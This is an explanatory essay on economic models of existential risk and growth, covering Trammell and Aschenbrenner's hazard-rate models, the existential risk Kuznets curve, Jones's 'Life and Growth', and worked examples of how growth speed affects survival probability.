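Permanent stagnation eventually ends in catastrophe if the hazard rate stays constant and above zero. If society stagnates at a level where the hazard rate is d, its chance of surviving another t years is e^(−dt), which approaches zero as t grows. A lower hazard rate increases the expected time before catastrophe but does not change this limit.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 state. The hazard rate was perhaps much lower then, but people would largely have to go through the past century's dangers again, including the nuclear standoffs, the heavily polluting industrialisation and the risks from biotechnology. If the shock kept recurring, one of these replays would presumably end in catastrophe. If each replay carried a 10% risk, for example, civilisation would have a 35% chance of surviving ten of them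 and a 0.5% chance of surviving fifty. Even after a single reset, the first atomic bombs would arrive only 21 years later if history ran at the same pace.

The proof depends on the hazard staying constant for ever, which may not be what people have in mind when they imagine a world without growth. In the online discussion, riceissa expected the hazard to fall if growth stopped. Alex HT suggested that riceissa might be picturing a society that stops expanding consumption but keeps working on safety, for instance by developing clean energy or improving relations between the United States and China. The hazard in such a society could eventually fall to zero. But under Trammell and Aschenbrenner's broad definition of technology, a society that keeps improving its safeguards has not stagnated. The proof is therefore an argument against halting all progress, including progress on safety, and most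 critics of growth don't want to go that far.

In *Strategy* (2026), an article in the business newsletter 2PM, Web Smith takes the proof as a reason for executives to speed up in a crisis. He writes that civilisation "is already falling" and that only forward movement softens the impact. The model does not support this advice, because speed helps only if safety can be reached. If the fall were unavoidable, going faster could not improve the chance of permanent survival and might bring the end closer.

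### Everything has to speed up together

The model assumes that technologies arrive in a fixed order and that everything affecting the hazard accelerates equally. But subsidising laboratories does not speed up a government's courts or diplomacy.

If technology speeds up but something else does not, the hazard at a given technology level is no longer fixed, but depends on how well prepared the rest of the world is when society reaches that level. Speeding up by some factor then lowers the risk only if the hazard at each level rises by less than that factor. This condition is not met in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own example, where safety measures improve only with calendar time.

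The problem is clearest when people apply the argument to a single technology. *AI acceleration*, an article in the pro-progress newsletter Faster, Please!, argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to danger. Suppose the hazard during these steps is 1% a year. Civilisation then has an 82% chance of surviving the 20-year route and a 95% chance of surviving the five-year one. But if only AI speeds up, treaties, inspectors and medical defences have a quarter of the time to catch up. If this raises the hazard to 5% a year, the chance of surviving the five-year route is only 78%, which is worse than the slow route. Nobody knows how much the hazard would rise. A model in which everything accelerates together can't establish the article's conclusion that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all.

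The model also leaves out danger from invention itself. To explain how this differs from the danger in the model, riceissa compared growth to crossing a fixed distance in the rain. Running keeps a person drier because the rain has less time to fall on them, but if the drops hung motionless in the air, a runner would hit as many as a walker. Trammell agreed that, in reality, the hazard depends partly on experiments that might go wrong.

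### A low starting point and a high peak

A participant in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, thinking of advanced AI, asked what would follow if risk were still low but had a very high peak ahead. If the peak is high enough, stopping where we are might be better than going through it, however quickly.

Trammell has used figures that resemble this picture. In the earlier discussion, riceissa took Ord's estimate of a roughly 19% chance of man-made existential catastrophe within a century and removed the dangers that depend on future inventions. This left between 0.3% and 4%, which riceissa thought a reasonable estimate if growth stopped. Trammell replied that most of Ord's risk comes from developments later in the century, so it is not part of today's hazard. He supposed that the present hazard was 1% per century, mostly from existing nuclear weapons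 and an unstable climate, and that halting growth might lower it to 0.8%. On these figures, a halt looks less effective at reducing today's danger, but it would avoid the later developments that carry most of the risk.

Suppose the present hazard is 1% per century, or 0.01% a year, and that climbing the peak adds 3 to the cumulative hazard, with safety on the other side. Only 5% of societies that climb would then survive. The chance of permanent survival is still a reason to climb, however high the peak, because a society that stops has no such chance. But a society that stops lasts 10,000 years on average and has a 90% chance of lasting 1,000. For about the next 30,000 years, it is more likely to have survived than one that climbed. If the peak carried only a 20% chance of catastrophe, this advantage would last about 2,200 years. Whether to stop therefore depends on how far ahead one looks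 and how much one values a small chance of surviving permanently.

If the model's assumptions hold, a society that does climb has a strong reason to hurry. Climbing twice as fast raises its chance of survival from 5% to 22%, and climbing half as fast lowers it to 0.25%. Someone who fears a very high peak could therefore reasonably want either to stop or to climb quickly, because a slow climb would give up both the long period of relative safety that stopping offers and most of the chance of surviving the climb.

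In the model, waiting before the climb also has no benefit, because the hazard at each level is fixed and the wait only adds danger. But as with a ten-year pause at a higher hazard, waiting can still help if people use the time to cut later risk. A century's delay here adds only 0.01 to cumulative risk. If people used that century to reduce the peak's cumulative risk from 3 to 2, their chance of survival would rise from 5% to 13%. A participant in the forum discussion observed that most people worried about existential risk are trying to flatten the peak, by getting society to devote more of its resources to safety, rather than trying to slow growth.

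## Do richer societies buy more safety?

If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, developing it faster helps only if the danger eventually falls. Aschenbrenner argued in a 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth* that as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and care more about staying alive, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate therefore rises while people are poor and falls once they are rich enough. He called this inverted U the existential risk Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who had proposed that inequality follows a similar path as countries develop. Economists already used the name for pollution that follows this pattern.

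### Consumption against safety

In the 2019 model, people produce either consumption goods or safety goods. Safety goods include pollution controls, treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, and equipment that keeps pathogens inside laboratories. Each kind of production employs workers, who make the goods, and scientists, who find better ways of making them. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β)

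where C is total consumption, H is the total output of safety goods, and δ̄ is a constant. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the danger, and β measures how strongly safety goods lower it. Aschenbrenner uses totals instead of amounts per person because the climate, for example, responds to total emissions.

He calls the difference ε − β the scale effect. In his simulation ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, so doubling both consumption and safety raises the hazard rate by about 7%. With these values, the hazard rate would grow without limit if society always devoted the same share of its people to safety. If β were larger than ε, the hazard rate would shrink towards zero even if that share never rose.

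Aschenbrenner thought it more likely that ε is larger, because output and danger have both grown over the past century even though the share of output spent on safety has probably risen from almost nothing. The inference is weak because he could find no good data on that share.

In the model, people are selfish and impatient, but they can move between jobs. As consumption grows, a year of life becomes worth more relative to a year's consumption, so workers, and later scientists, move into safety work. If gamma is above 1 and the scale effect is not too large, the hazard rate eventually falls exponentially, which leaves some chance of permanent survival. Consumption keeps growing, but more slowly than safety.

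With a hazard rate of about 0.1% a year today, the simulation gives a 19.3% probability of survival. Aschenbrenner then raised population growth from 1% to 2% for 30 years, which speeds up research because more people have more ideas, and the probability rose to 20.8%. As in the simpler model, the faster-growing society has a higher hazard rate at first, here for hundreds of years.

A boom that later reverses has the opposite effect. When population grows by 2% a year for 40 years and then not at all for 40, the economy returns to its old path, and the probability of survival falls by 0.17 percentage points. A slump followed by a full catch-up raises it. So the draft gives some support for a short slowdown, provided that society later catches up fully, but a slowdown that leaves society permanently behind its old path makes survival less likely.

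In *Securing posterity*, an essay for a general audience published in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner says that the risk can fall despite society's impatience. He put the conclusion more strongly in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, a page that introduces the essay: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

### When safety cannot keep up

That conclusion does not hold throughout the 2019 model. If the scale effect is large enough, a catastrophe is certain whatever society does.

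Progress in safety depends on the number of people who can work on it. Suppose the population grows by 1% a year and the resulting research raises output per person by 0.5% a year in the long run. Even if nearly everyone works on safety, safety goods per person grow by only 0.5% a year. With ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3, population growth raises the hazard rate by 0.1% a year and better safety technology lowers it by 0.15%, so the hazard can fall as long as consumption per person stays constant. With ε at 0.75 and β at 0.45, population growth raises the hazard rate by 0.3% a year and better technology lowers it by only 0.225%, so the hazard rises for ever.

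In general, catastrophe is unavoidable if (ε − β)/β is larger than the percentage growth in output per person that each 1% of population growth brings in the long run. Aschenbrenner cites a plausible range of 0.5 to 2 for this growth figure, and recent evidence that ideas are getting harder to find points to the low end. Halting population growth would not help, because progress in safety would also stop and the hazard would stay the same. People could contain the danger by consuming less and less, but eventually their lives would not be worth living.

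He called this case "surprisingly possible" but set it aside, partly because no policy could give such a world a chance of permanent survival. Ignoring such worlds is sensible when choosing between policies if permanent survival is the only aim, but it is not evidence that the real world has such a chance.

### A planner who can give up consumption

The December 2024 draft by Trammell and Aschenbrenner drops the separate safety industry. Technology grows at a fixed rate, and a planner decides only how much of the possible consumption to give up. Consumption and the hazard rate are

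C = A × x

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where A is the technology level and x, between 0 and 1, is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. The planner can lower x by banning risky production methods or by spending on protections such as pandemic detection.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology therefore doubles the hazard if x stays the same, while halving x cuts the hazard to a quarter. If technology doubles and society devotes the entire gain to safety, x halves, consumption stays the same and the hazard halves. They assume that β is larger than α so that this is possible. Otherwise, society could survive only by letting consumption shrink towards zero, which they regard as another way of destroying civilisation.

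The planner wants as much benefit from consumption as possible over time, but gives less weight to later years and gets nothing after a catastrophe. The benefit from consuming C is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ)

for any gamma other than 1. A consumption level of 1 is the point at which life is only just worth living. When gamma is 1.5, the benefit is 1 at a consumption level of 4, 1.5 at 16 and 1.8 at 100, and it never reaches 2. A rich society has little to gain from more consumption and nearly everything to lose from a catastrophe.

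At first the planner gives up nothing, because people are poor and the future is worth less, and the hazard rises with technology. Eventually safety becomes worth paying for. From then on, the planner chooses x so that

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

where v is the discounted value of civilisation's future. The left side is the benefit of a small percentage increase in consumption, and the right side is the expected loss from the extra danger that comes with it. What happens next depends on gamma:

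- **Gamma above 1.** The left side shrinks as people get richer, while v rises towards a ceiling, so the hazard has to fall. At a gamma of 1.5, it eventually halves each time consumption quadruples.
- **Gamma below 1.** The left side and v grow at the same rate, so the hazard settles at a constant level.
- **Gamma exactly 1.** The left side stays constant and v grows in proportion to time, so the hazard falls like 1/t, which is slightly too slow for permanent survival.

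Survival is therefore possible only if gamma is above 1. This result holds at any discount rate, so the planner does not need to care about the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite studies of investment and of how much people choose to work as evidence that gamma is above 1. Those studies cover people at ordinary incomes, but in the model, survival requires gamma to stay above 1 however rich people become.

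### A 65% chance of survival

The simulation in the December 2024 draft uses a discount rate of 2%, growth of 2% a year, a gamma of 1.5 and a current hazard of about 0.1% a year. It values a year of life at four times annual consumption per person. Trammell and Aschenbrenner based that multiple on an estimate of about five for the United States in 2019, adjusted for later growth and for other countries.

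The planner starts giving up consumption about 25 years from now, when the hazard is near 0.18% a year. The hazard then falls, at a long-run rate of 0.4% a year. The probability of survival from today onwards is about 65%.

This is not a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α and β partly to make the curve easy to see on a graph, with the hazard turning downwards about a century after 1949. The 2019 simulation used the same γ, discount rate, present hazard and value of life, but gave a survival probability of 19.3%, largely because the danger lasted centuries longer. Comparisons between growth paths within one simulation are more informative than the survival probability from either simulation.

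In one such comparison, technology suddenly jumps ahead by ten years, a rise of 22%. The jump removes about 0.011 of cumulative risk and raises the probability of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The whole gain comes from spending less time in danger, because the planner would not have spent anything on safety during the skipped decade. The planner's later spending matters because it keeps the rest of the risk finite. For comparison, a 10% cut in the hazard at every future date would raise the probability of survival by nearly 3 percentage points.

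A permanent change in growth has much larger effects. Halving the growth rate from today onward would at least double cumulative risk, which would lower the probability of survival to 42% or less. Doubling the growth rate would raise the probability of survival to at least 81%. The effects could be larger than these figures because the planner also takes more care when expecting faster growth.

A century after the planner in this simulation starts trading consumption for safety, society is giving up about 70% of what it could consume, although people still consume about twice as much as they did at the start. Growth reduces risk in the model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their result is not an argument against regulation. They distance themselves from the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which could be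 read as opposing any serious restriction of technology.

Under some other assumptions about the hazard, the planner would eventually stop consumption from growing while technology kept improving. Someone who calls for consumption to stop growing could therefore accept the model and still want faster technological progress.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic version, nobody spends anything on safety while the hazard is rising, which does not fit the past century. They also tried other formulas. In one, the first small precautions are extremely effective, so spending and the hazard rise together for a while, and the long-run result stays the same. In another, safeguards back each other up, so two that each fail 10% of the time both fail only 1% of the time. Safety is then cheaper, and with the simulation's values for growth and gamma, the hazard eventually falls by 1% a year instead of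 0.4%.

In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe two indirect ways technological development can lower risk. One is the Kuznets curve, and the other is that development brings technological solutions sooner. Either could be enough on its own, so even if rich societies won't pay for safety, new inventions might still provide it.

### How slow is too slow

Technology does not have to grow exponentially for the planner to succeed, but it can't slow down too much. Let the technology level grow as t^k, where t is time and k is a positive number. The planner's choices then make the hazard fall like

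t^(−k(β−α)(γ−1)/(β+γ−1))

The fall is faster than 1/t, as permanent survival requires, only if

k > (β + γ − 1)/((β − α)(γ − 1))

The December 2024 draft has α − β where it should have β − α. This error would make the right side negative, so any growth would seem to be enough.

With the simulation's numbers, k has to be above 5. At exactly 5, the technology level rises 32-fold each time t doubles, and the hazard only halves. The requirement depends heavily on gamma:

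| Gamma | Time for the hazard to halve in the long run, at 2% annual growth | Value that k must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 728 years | 21 |
| 1.5 | 173 years | 5 |
| 2 | 104 years | 3 |
| 3 | 69 years | 2 |

The growth rate on such a path is k/t, so it keeps falling but never reaches zero. Compare two societies that both grow by 2% a year now, one with a k of 4 and the other with a k of 6. After 200 years the first is growing by 1% a year and the second by 1.2%. After 1,000 years the rates are 0.33% and 0.46%. Few people would notice the difference, but at a gamma of 1.5 only the second society has any chance of permanent survival.

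What matters is how growth behaves over thousands of years, so even a century of slower growth is not fatal in itself.

### Is consumption the source of the danger?

David Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that the time of perils is temporary, according to *Summary*, an online digest of his paper *High risk, low reward*. But he objects that the 2019 model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while the worst risks plausibly come from technological growth. An engineered pathogen is dangerous because people know how to make it, regardless of how much they consume. Without the link to consumption, he sees no strong reason in the model to expect these risks to fall.

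Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that the later model withstands this criticism. Its hazard rate rises with the level of technology itself, so danger can grow even if the planner keeps consumption from growing with it. The planner can still lower the danger by restricting how people use the technology or by paying for defences.

This answers the objection as Thorstad stated it, but the disagreement is now about whether β is larger than α. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling technology while holding consumption constant halves the hazard. If α is 2 and β is 1.5, it raises the hazard by 41%, even though the entire gain goes to safety. Inspections may well keep up with real nuclear weapons, but it is much less clear that any spending could keep up with Bostrom's "easy nukes". Assuming that β is larger than α excludes a world in which destruction stays easier than defence.

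### What people pay for safety now

The model predicts that as people get richer, the value they place on a year of life grows faster than their consumption. With gamma at 1.5, a year of life is worth four times a year's consumption today and will be worth about 6.5 times a year's consumption once consumption has doubled, so its value in money will have more than tripled.

Economists estimate such values from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, or the extra wages they demand for small increases. They use these amounts to calculate the value of a statistical life, which is the total that a group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. Richer people generally pay more, but published estimates differ on whether the value rises faster than income. If it rose only in proportion to income, the value of a year of life would stay at four times a year's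 consumption, and growth would do much less to make people cautious.

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), fairly standard assumptions imply that a society will "pivot to safety" as it gets richer, accepting slower growth for a better chance of survival. The size of the pivot depends strongly on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption rises. Health care fits this pattern, since people appear to have consumed more of it as they got richer, as well as paying higher prices. But someone who buys medical treatment gets most of the benefit, whereas everyone alive benefits from preventing human extinction, so each person can hope that others will pay for it.

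The record on pollution is similarly mixed. Sulphur dioxide and soot have fallen in many rich countries, where the voters who pay for cleaner air also breathe it. Carbon dioxide harms people all over the world and long after its release, and worldwide emissions have kept rising even though some rich countries have cut theirs. Existential risk is more like carbon dioxide than soot, because it too threatens people in other countries and future generations. But pollution does its damage gradually, so a country can see the harm and correct its policy, whereas nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe.

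Spending specifically on existential risk is tiny. Ord put it at about $100 million a year in 2020, while worldwide consumption is about $72.5 trillion, or 725,000 times as much. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think his figure probably greatly understates what society gives up for safety, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and much of the spending on smaller disasters that would also help against large ones. They add that 300 years ago people had barely conceived of a man-made existential catastrophe and seem to have spent nothing on preventing one. The share has therefore risen with income, as the model predicts, but we would see the same two or three centuries of rising risk and spending even if the hazard were never going to fall. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in 2019 that the time scales are too long for an easy test.

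### Governments are not the planner

2PM says of the Kuznets curve that growth "builds its own seatbelts". But in the model, someone has to decide to give up consumption for safety, and real governments may not do so.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2024 that governments spend far too little on preventing existential catastrophes, even if one discounts the future at a conventional rate. They estimated that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over ten years, or 0.064% of the world's consumption, would cut the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade by about a twentieth, from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this estimate, which implies a β of about 87, compared with 2 in the simulation.

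If that value held at higher levels of spending, a planner with the simulation's other values would already be giving up about 3.5% of consumption for safety and would have removed roughly 95% of the hazard. This extrapolates the estimate a long way, to about 50 times the spending that Shulman and Thornley considered. It still suggests that safety may be much cheaper than the simulation implies and that governments are not buying it.

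Rivalry between states could explain part of the failure. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed to criticisms by Shulman, who stresses that the model has one planner while the world has many competing states. The effect can be large even if the states are not hostile. If ten equal countries each chose and paid for their own precautions, each would remove only a tenth of the danger that all ten could remove together. With the simulation's other values unchanged, the hazard would rise for about a century instead of 25 years and peak near 0.9% a year. The probability of survival would be about 11% instead of 65%.

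The hazard in this example still falls eventually, so faster growth still helps. An arms race is worse, because each country wants dangerous technology to protect itself from the others. A country that fears conquest may accept a risk of global catastrophe no matter how much its people consume, and greater wealth lets it build more weapons.

*The Economics of p(doom)* likewise says that the Kuznets curve might not appear if coordination is poor, or if people recognise the danger too late. Aschenbrenner conceded in 2019 that society probably does not spend the right amount on safety, because every country benefits from what the others spend. His defence was that nobody can know what institutions will exist in hundreds of years, and that those institutions are likely to aim at the best policy for an impatient public. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that a slowdown reduces cumulative risk only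 if policy fails severely, and for long enough to outweigh the benefits of growth.

The table below uses their simulation to estimate how long that is. It is an illustration and is not part of their draft. It assumes that society takes no precautions until a certain date, whatever the growth rate, and then behaves like the planner.

| When society can start buying safety | Probability of survival at 2% growth | Probability of survival at 1% growth |
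|---|---|---|
| As soon as the planner would want to | 65% | 42% |
| 50 years from now | 64% | 42% |
| 125 years from now | 42% | 39% |
| 175 years from now | 14% | 33% |

In this simulation, faster growth is safer unless governments take more than about 130 years to start acting. A long delay favours slower growth because unrestrained growth of 2% a year raises the hazard to about 3.6% a year after 175 years, while growth of 1% raises it to only 0.6%. If the hazard were higher today, or if dangers grew faster than the economy, slower growth would become safer after a shorter delay.

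If society never starts spending on safety, the hazard rises forever and civilisation cannot survive permanently at either growth rate. Slower growth only gives people more time. If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year, civilisation has an even chance of lasting 135 years at 2% growth and 207 years at 1%.

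## Is there a growth rate that makes survival most likely?

Growing faster gets a society past its existing dangers sooner. But inventing things can itself be dangerous, and inventing them faster may increase the danger. In their talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave as examples a virology laboratory at the frontier of research and an AI whose effects are immediate but unknown in advance. A society that faces both kinds of danger could grow too slowly or too fast, and its safest growth rate would lie in between.

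### Growth as Russian roulette

*Life and Growth* (Jones 2013; final version 2016) compares research to Russian roulette. In its simplest model, each generation lives for one period and decides whether to do research. If it does, there is a small probability π that everyone in the generation dies, and otherwise consumption rises by a fixed percentage. If it doesn't, consumption stays the same and there is no danger.

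To a close approximation, a generation does research as long as

g > π/(1 − π) × V

where g is the rise in consumption from one round of research, and V is the value of a round of life divided by what people consume in it. If V is 4, people will accept a chance of disaster of up to about 0.5% in return for a 2% rise in consumption. If V is 20, they will accept only 0.1%.

When gamma is below 1, V settles at a constant value as consumption grows, so if research is worth the danger once people are rich, it stays worth it for ever. When gamma is 1 or more, V keeps rising with consumption, so people eventually have too much to lose and stop doing research, however small the chance of disaster.

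Treat each year as a round, and let research raise consumption by 2% with a 0.1% chance of disaster. If gamma is 1.5 and V is 4 today, people stop once consumption is about 13 times its present level, which takes about 130 years. They have an 88% chance of getting that far, and after that nothing endangers them. (Jones brings in a new generation after each disaster. For an existential catastrophe, one has to add that the game then ends.)

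Jones's model gives civilisation a chance of permanent survival even when gamma is exactly 1, because society can stop advancing its technology and Jones assumes that it is then perfectly safe. In the Kuznets model of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, technology keeps advancing, so gamma has to be above 1 for the hazard to fall fast enough.

Jones (2010), in an earlier draft of *Life and Growth*, compares growth to driving, which can be slow and safe or fast and reckless. He recalls that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. If the war had happened and killed much of humanity, Jones writes, the inventions of the previous 30 years would in some sense seem not to have been worth it.

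In that draft, each generation chooses how fast to grow, and its death rate rises in proportion to the growth rate. In Jones's numerical example, with gamma at 0.5, each generation accepts a one in three chance of dying early to become five times as rich as the one before. With the same danger and a gamma of 2, growth slows as people get richer. Growth and the deaths it causes fall to zero as consumption approaches 11 times the level at which life is only just worth living.

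Jones thinks both simple models leave out something important, that research also saves lives. His fuller model has two kinds of ideas, one for consumption and one for safety, much like Aschenbrenner's later model from 2019. In this model, concern for safety can slow consumption growth, for example from 4% a year to 1%, but never stops it. Total output does not slow down. Scientists and workers move into making life safer, so people consume less than they could while technology continues to advance. Someone who accepts this model can therefore want consumption to grow slowly without wanting research to slow down.

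### Why stopping is different from slowing

In the roulette model, people who played two rounds a year instead of one would reach the stopping point in 65 years instead of 130. Their chance of getting there would still be 88%, because it depends on how many rounds they play before they stop.

Suppose ten dangerous experiments lie ahead, each with a 5% chance of ending civilisation, and nothing else is dangerous. A society that carries out all ten, quickly or slowly, has a 60% chance of surviving, while one that stops for good after three has an 86% chance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that slowing down only postpones the later experiments, which stopping would avoid.

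Near-zero growth is therefore very different from no growth. At 0.01% a year, technology takes about 6,900 years to double, but a society that lasts still passes through every level that a faster-growing one does.

Stopping has to be permanent and apply to everyone, or somebody will eventually carry out the remaining experiments. It also leaves existing dangers in place. In the example, even a standing hazard of only 0.01% a year would mean that stopping after three experiments lost its advantage after about 3,600 years.

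### When several inventions arrive at once

*Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, a forum critique of Aschenbrenner's first draft, considered what would happen if the danger depended on how fast the technology for producing consumption goods was changing. The draft tied the danger to production, which the critique found more reasonable than it might look, because ideas in academic papers do no direct damage. A civilisation could know how to build nuclear weapons and be quite safe as long as it never built them. This defence is weaker when the experiment itself is the danger, as it might be in a virology laboratory.

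Trammell and Aschenbrenner later added the speed of technological development to their hazard formula:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β

As before, A is the technology level and x is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy. The new term, Ȧ, is how fast A rises. One can think of it as the number of technologies that people introduce in a year, each of which raises A by one unit.

The exponent ζ (zeta) determines whether introducing several technologies at once is more or less dangerous than introducing the same ones one after another. Doubling the number introduced each year multiplies the annual hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time needed to introduce them all, so the total danger is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1).

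The table shows the chance of surviving a list of inventions that carries a cumulative risk of 0.2 at the present pace, if people take no extra precautions.

| ζ | Half speed | Present pace | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 82% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 87% | 82% | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 67% |

When ζ is 0, the formula reduces to the earlier one, in which only the technology level matters. Faster development lowers the total risk when ζ is below 1 and raises it when ζ is above 1. At 1, as in Jones's model, speed makes no difference.

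The value of ζ could plausibly be above or below 1. Inspectors who can examine one new laboratory technique a year may miss something if four arrive together, two new technologies may be dangerous only in combination, and diplomats negotiating treaties may fall further behind as inventions come faster. Any of these would push ζ above 1. But some inventions are remedies for others, and a faster pace shortens the wait for the remedy, which pushes ζ down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave the value open and do not try to measure it.

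The exponent α also matters because it determines whether later inventions are more dangerous than earlier ones. If α is −1 and ζ is 1, every 1% rise in the technology level is equally dangerous, however advanced society already is. This is essentially Jones's case. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that if technology has long grown at a roughly constant percentage rate, the hazard can have risen only if each 1% step has become more dangerous. In their formula, this requires α + ζ to be above zero.

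### How a planner changes the threshold

The table assumes that people take no extra care when growth speeds up. But a planner who already gives up some consumption for safety will give up more if the danger rises. This moves the threshold for ζ from 1 to 1 + β/(γ−1).

The derivation has three steps. With the new hazard formula, the planner's rule for balancing consumption against danger makes x, at any given technology level, proportional to

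Ȧ^(−ζ/(β+γ−1))

so faster development makes the planner cut consumption. Putting this x back into the hazard formula makes the hazard proportional to

Ȧ^(ζ(γ−1)/(β+γ−1))

which rises with speed more slowly than Ȧ^ζ. Finally, going faster means spending less time at each level, so one divides by Ȧ. Total risk falls with speed if the exponent on Ȧ is then below zero, and this is true when ζ is less than 1 + β/(γ−1).

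With the values from their simulation, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold is 5. If ζ = 2, α = −1 and the speed of development doubles without anyone reacting, the annual hazard quadruples, development takes half as long and the total risk doubles. A planner would respond by cutting consumption by 43% for as long as the faster pace lasted. The annual hazard would then rise by only 32%, and the total risk would fall by about a third.

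A threshold of 5 is too high to matter much in practice. Society can contain the danger without letting consumption shrink towards nothing only if β is larger than α + ζ. If β is 2 and α is at least −1, ζ must therefore be below 3, well under the threshold. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the same is true for any γ between 1 and 2, if α is at least −1. Under these conditions, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk once precautions are under way.

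The threshold stays at 1 until the planner starts giving up consumption, which does not happen for another 25 years in the paper's simulation. If inventions are more dangerous when they come together, an acceleration today would raise the risk even under perfect policy. The result also depends on governments being willing to make enormous sacrifices. Few electorates would accept a 43% cut in consumption because research had sped up, and if governments imposed only a small part of it, the total risk in the example would rise.

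The threshold falls as gamma rises because a high gamma means that further cuts in consumption soon become painful, so the planner reacts less to a sudden increase in danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that this may seem counterintuitive, since a high gamma is also what makes rich societies cautious. With gamma at 3 in the example, the planner would cut consumption by 29% instead of 43%. The annual hazard would double while the time halved, so the acceleration would make no difference to survival.

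These calculations cover only brief accelerations. A long one also changes how much the future is worth, and so how much the planner will give up to protect it. In the earlier model, faster growth always made the future more valuable. When invention is dangerous, faster growth can make it less valuable, and Jones's planner would at some point rather stop growth altogether. According to the paper, though, a complete halt is optimal only for very particular values of the exponents. If ζ is above 1, for example, each invention carries almost no danger when inventions come very slowly, so there is little reason to give them up.

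### Safety measures that experiments share

The planner's higher threshold also depends on the formula's assumption that giving up a given share of consumption for safety reduces the danger of every experiment under way by the same proportion, no matter how many there are. Economists call such safety measures nonrival, because protecting one experiment doesn't reduce the protection available to the others.

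Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain this with two experiments. Halving the danger of each means giving up roughly half of consumption for as long as the experiments last. People have to do this for two periods if they run the experiments one after the other, but for only one if they run them together. Going faster therefore reduces how much consumption they must give up for the same safety, so the planner chooses more safety.

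Some protections work like this. A network that monitors wastewater for new diseases costs the same whether ten laboratories are working with pathogens or twenty, and it can catch a leak from any of them. But twenty laboratories need twice as many sealed cabinets as ten. If every precaution were like the cabinets, running the experiments at the same time would save nothing on safety. It would also make safety harder to pay for, because spreading the same total over fewer years would make each year's cut in consumption more painful.

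Real safety work is a mixture, and the mixture probably differs between technologies. The paper calls its model "in no sense a thorough study" of growth and transition risk. It concludes only that policy can change how speed affects the danger from invention, and that this effect remains ambiguous even when policy is ideal.

### The safest growth rate

The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* considers both standing dangers and dangerous inventions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least cumulative risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, they write, consumption and survival do not conflict, so a society growing more slowly could speed up and become both richer and more likely to survive.

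2PM reproduces a passage from the paper that gives two conditions for the safest growth rate. The rate can be finite if the danger from experiments is strictly convex in their number, meaning that each additional experiment in a year adds more danger than the one before. It is above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

Both conditions follow from some simple algebra. Let s be the annual hazard from existing technology, and let f(g) be the annual hazard from inventing things when technology grows at rate g. Technology takes 1/g years to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Over that stretch, cumulative risk is

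s/g + f(g)/g

The first term gets smaller as growth speeds up, because the society spends less time with its existing dangers. This term increases without limit as g approaches zero, so a growth rate very close to zero can't be the safest. If f is strictly convex, the second term gets larger as growth speeds up. At the safest rate, a small increase in growth would add as much to the second term as it took off the first.

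Without a standing hazard, only the second term is left, and the slower society is always safer. If f is proportional to g or rises more slowly, the second term never increases with speed. In that case no finite rate is safest, because growing faster would always lower the risk.

### A worked example

The following numbers are purely illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose the annual hazard is

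0.001 + 2.5g²

so that existing technology contributes 0.1% a year and the danger from invention quadruples when growth doubles. The table gives the cumulative risk while technology grows by a factor of e.

| Growth rate | Years needed | Risk from existing technology | Risk from invention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.213 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 2% | 50 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
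| 4% | 25 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| 8% | 12.5 | 0.013 | 0.200 | 0.213 |

The safest rate is 2%. If a society growing at 1% speeds up to 2%, it gets richer sooner and its chance of surviving the stretch rises from 88% to 90%. Speeding up again to 4% makes it richer still but lowers that chance back to 88%. Missing the safest rate by a factor of two in either direction reduces the chance of survival by only about two percentage points, but the reduction is nearly ten points for a factor of four.

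Here too, the faster path looks worse at first. Suppose everything is safe once technology has grown by a factor of e. For the first 80 years, the society growing at 2% is more likely to have suffered a catastrophe than the one growing at 1%, and for the first 100 years, it is more likely to have suffered one than a society that stops growing.

If existing technology were only a quarter as dangerous, with a risk of 0.025% a year, the safest growth rate would fall to 1%. Cumulative risk would then be 0.05 at 1% growth, and about 0.06 at either 0.5% or 2%. Nuclear disarmament could reduce the danger in this way. It would make the world safer at any growth rate and strengthen the case for inventing new technology more slowly, since waiting would be less dangerous. An arms race that made existing technology more dangerous would have the opposite effect.

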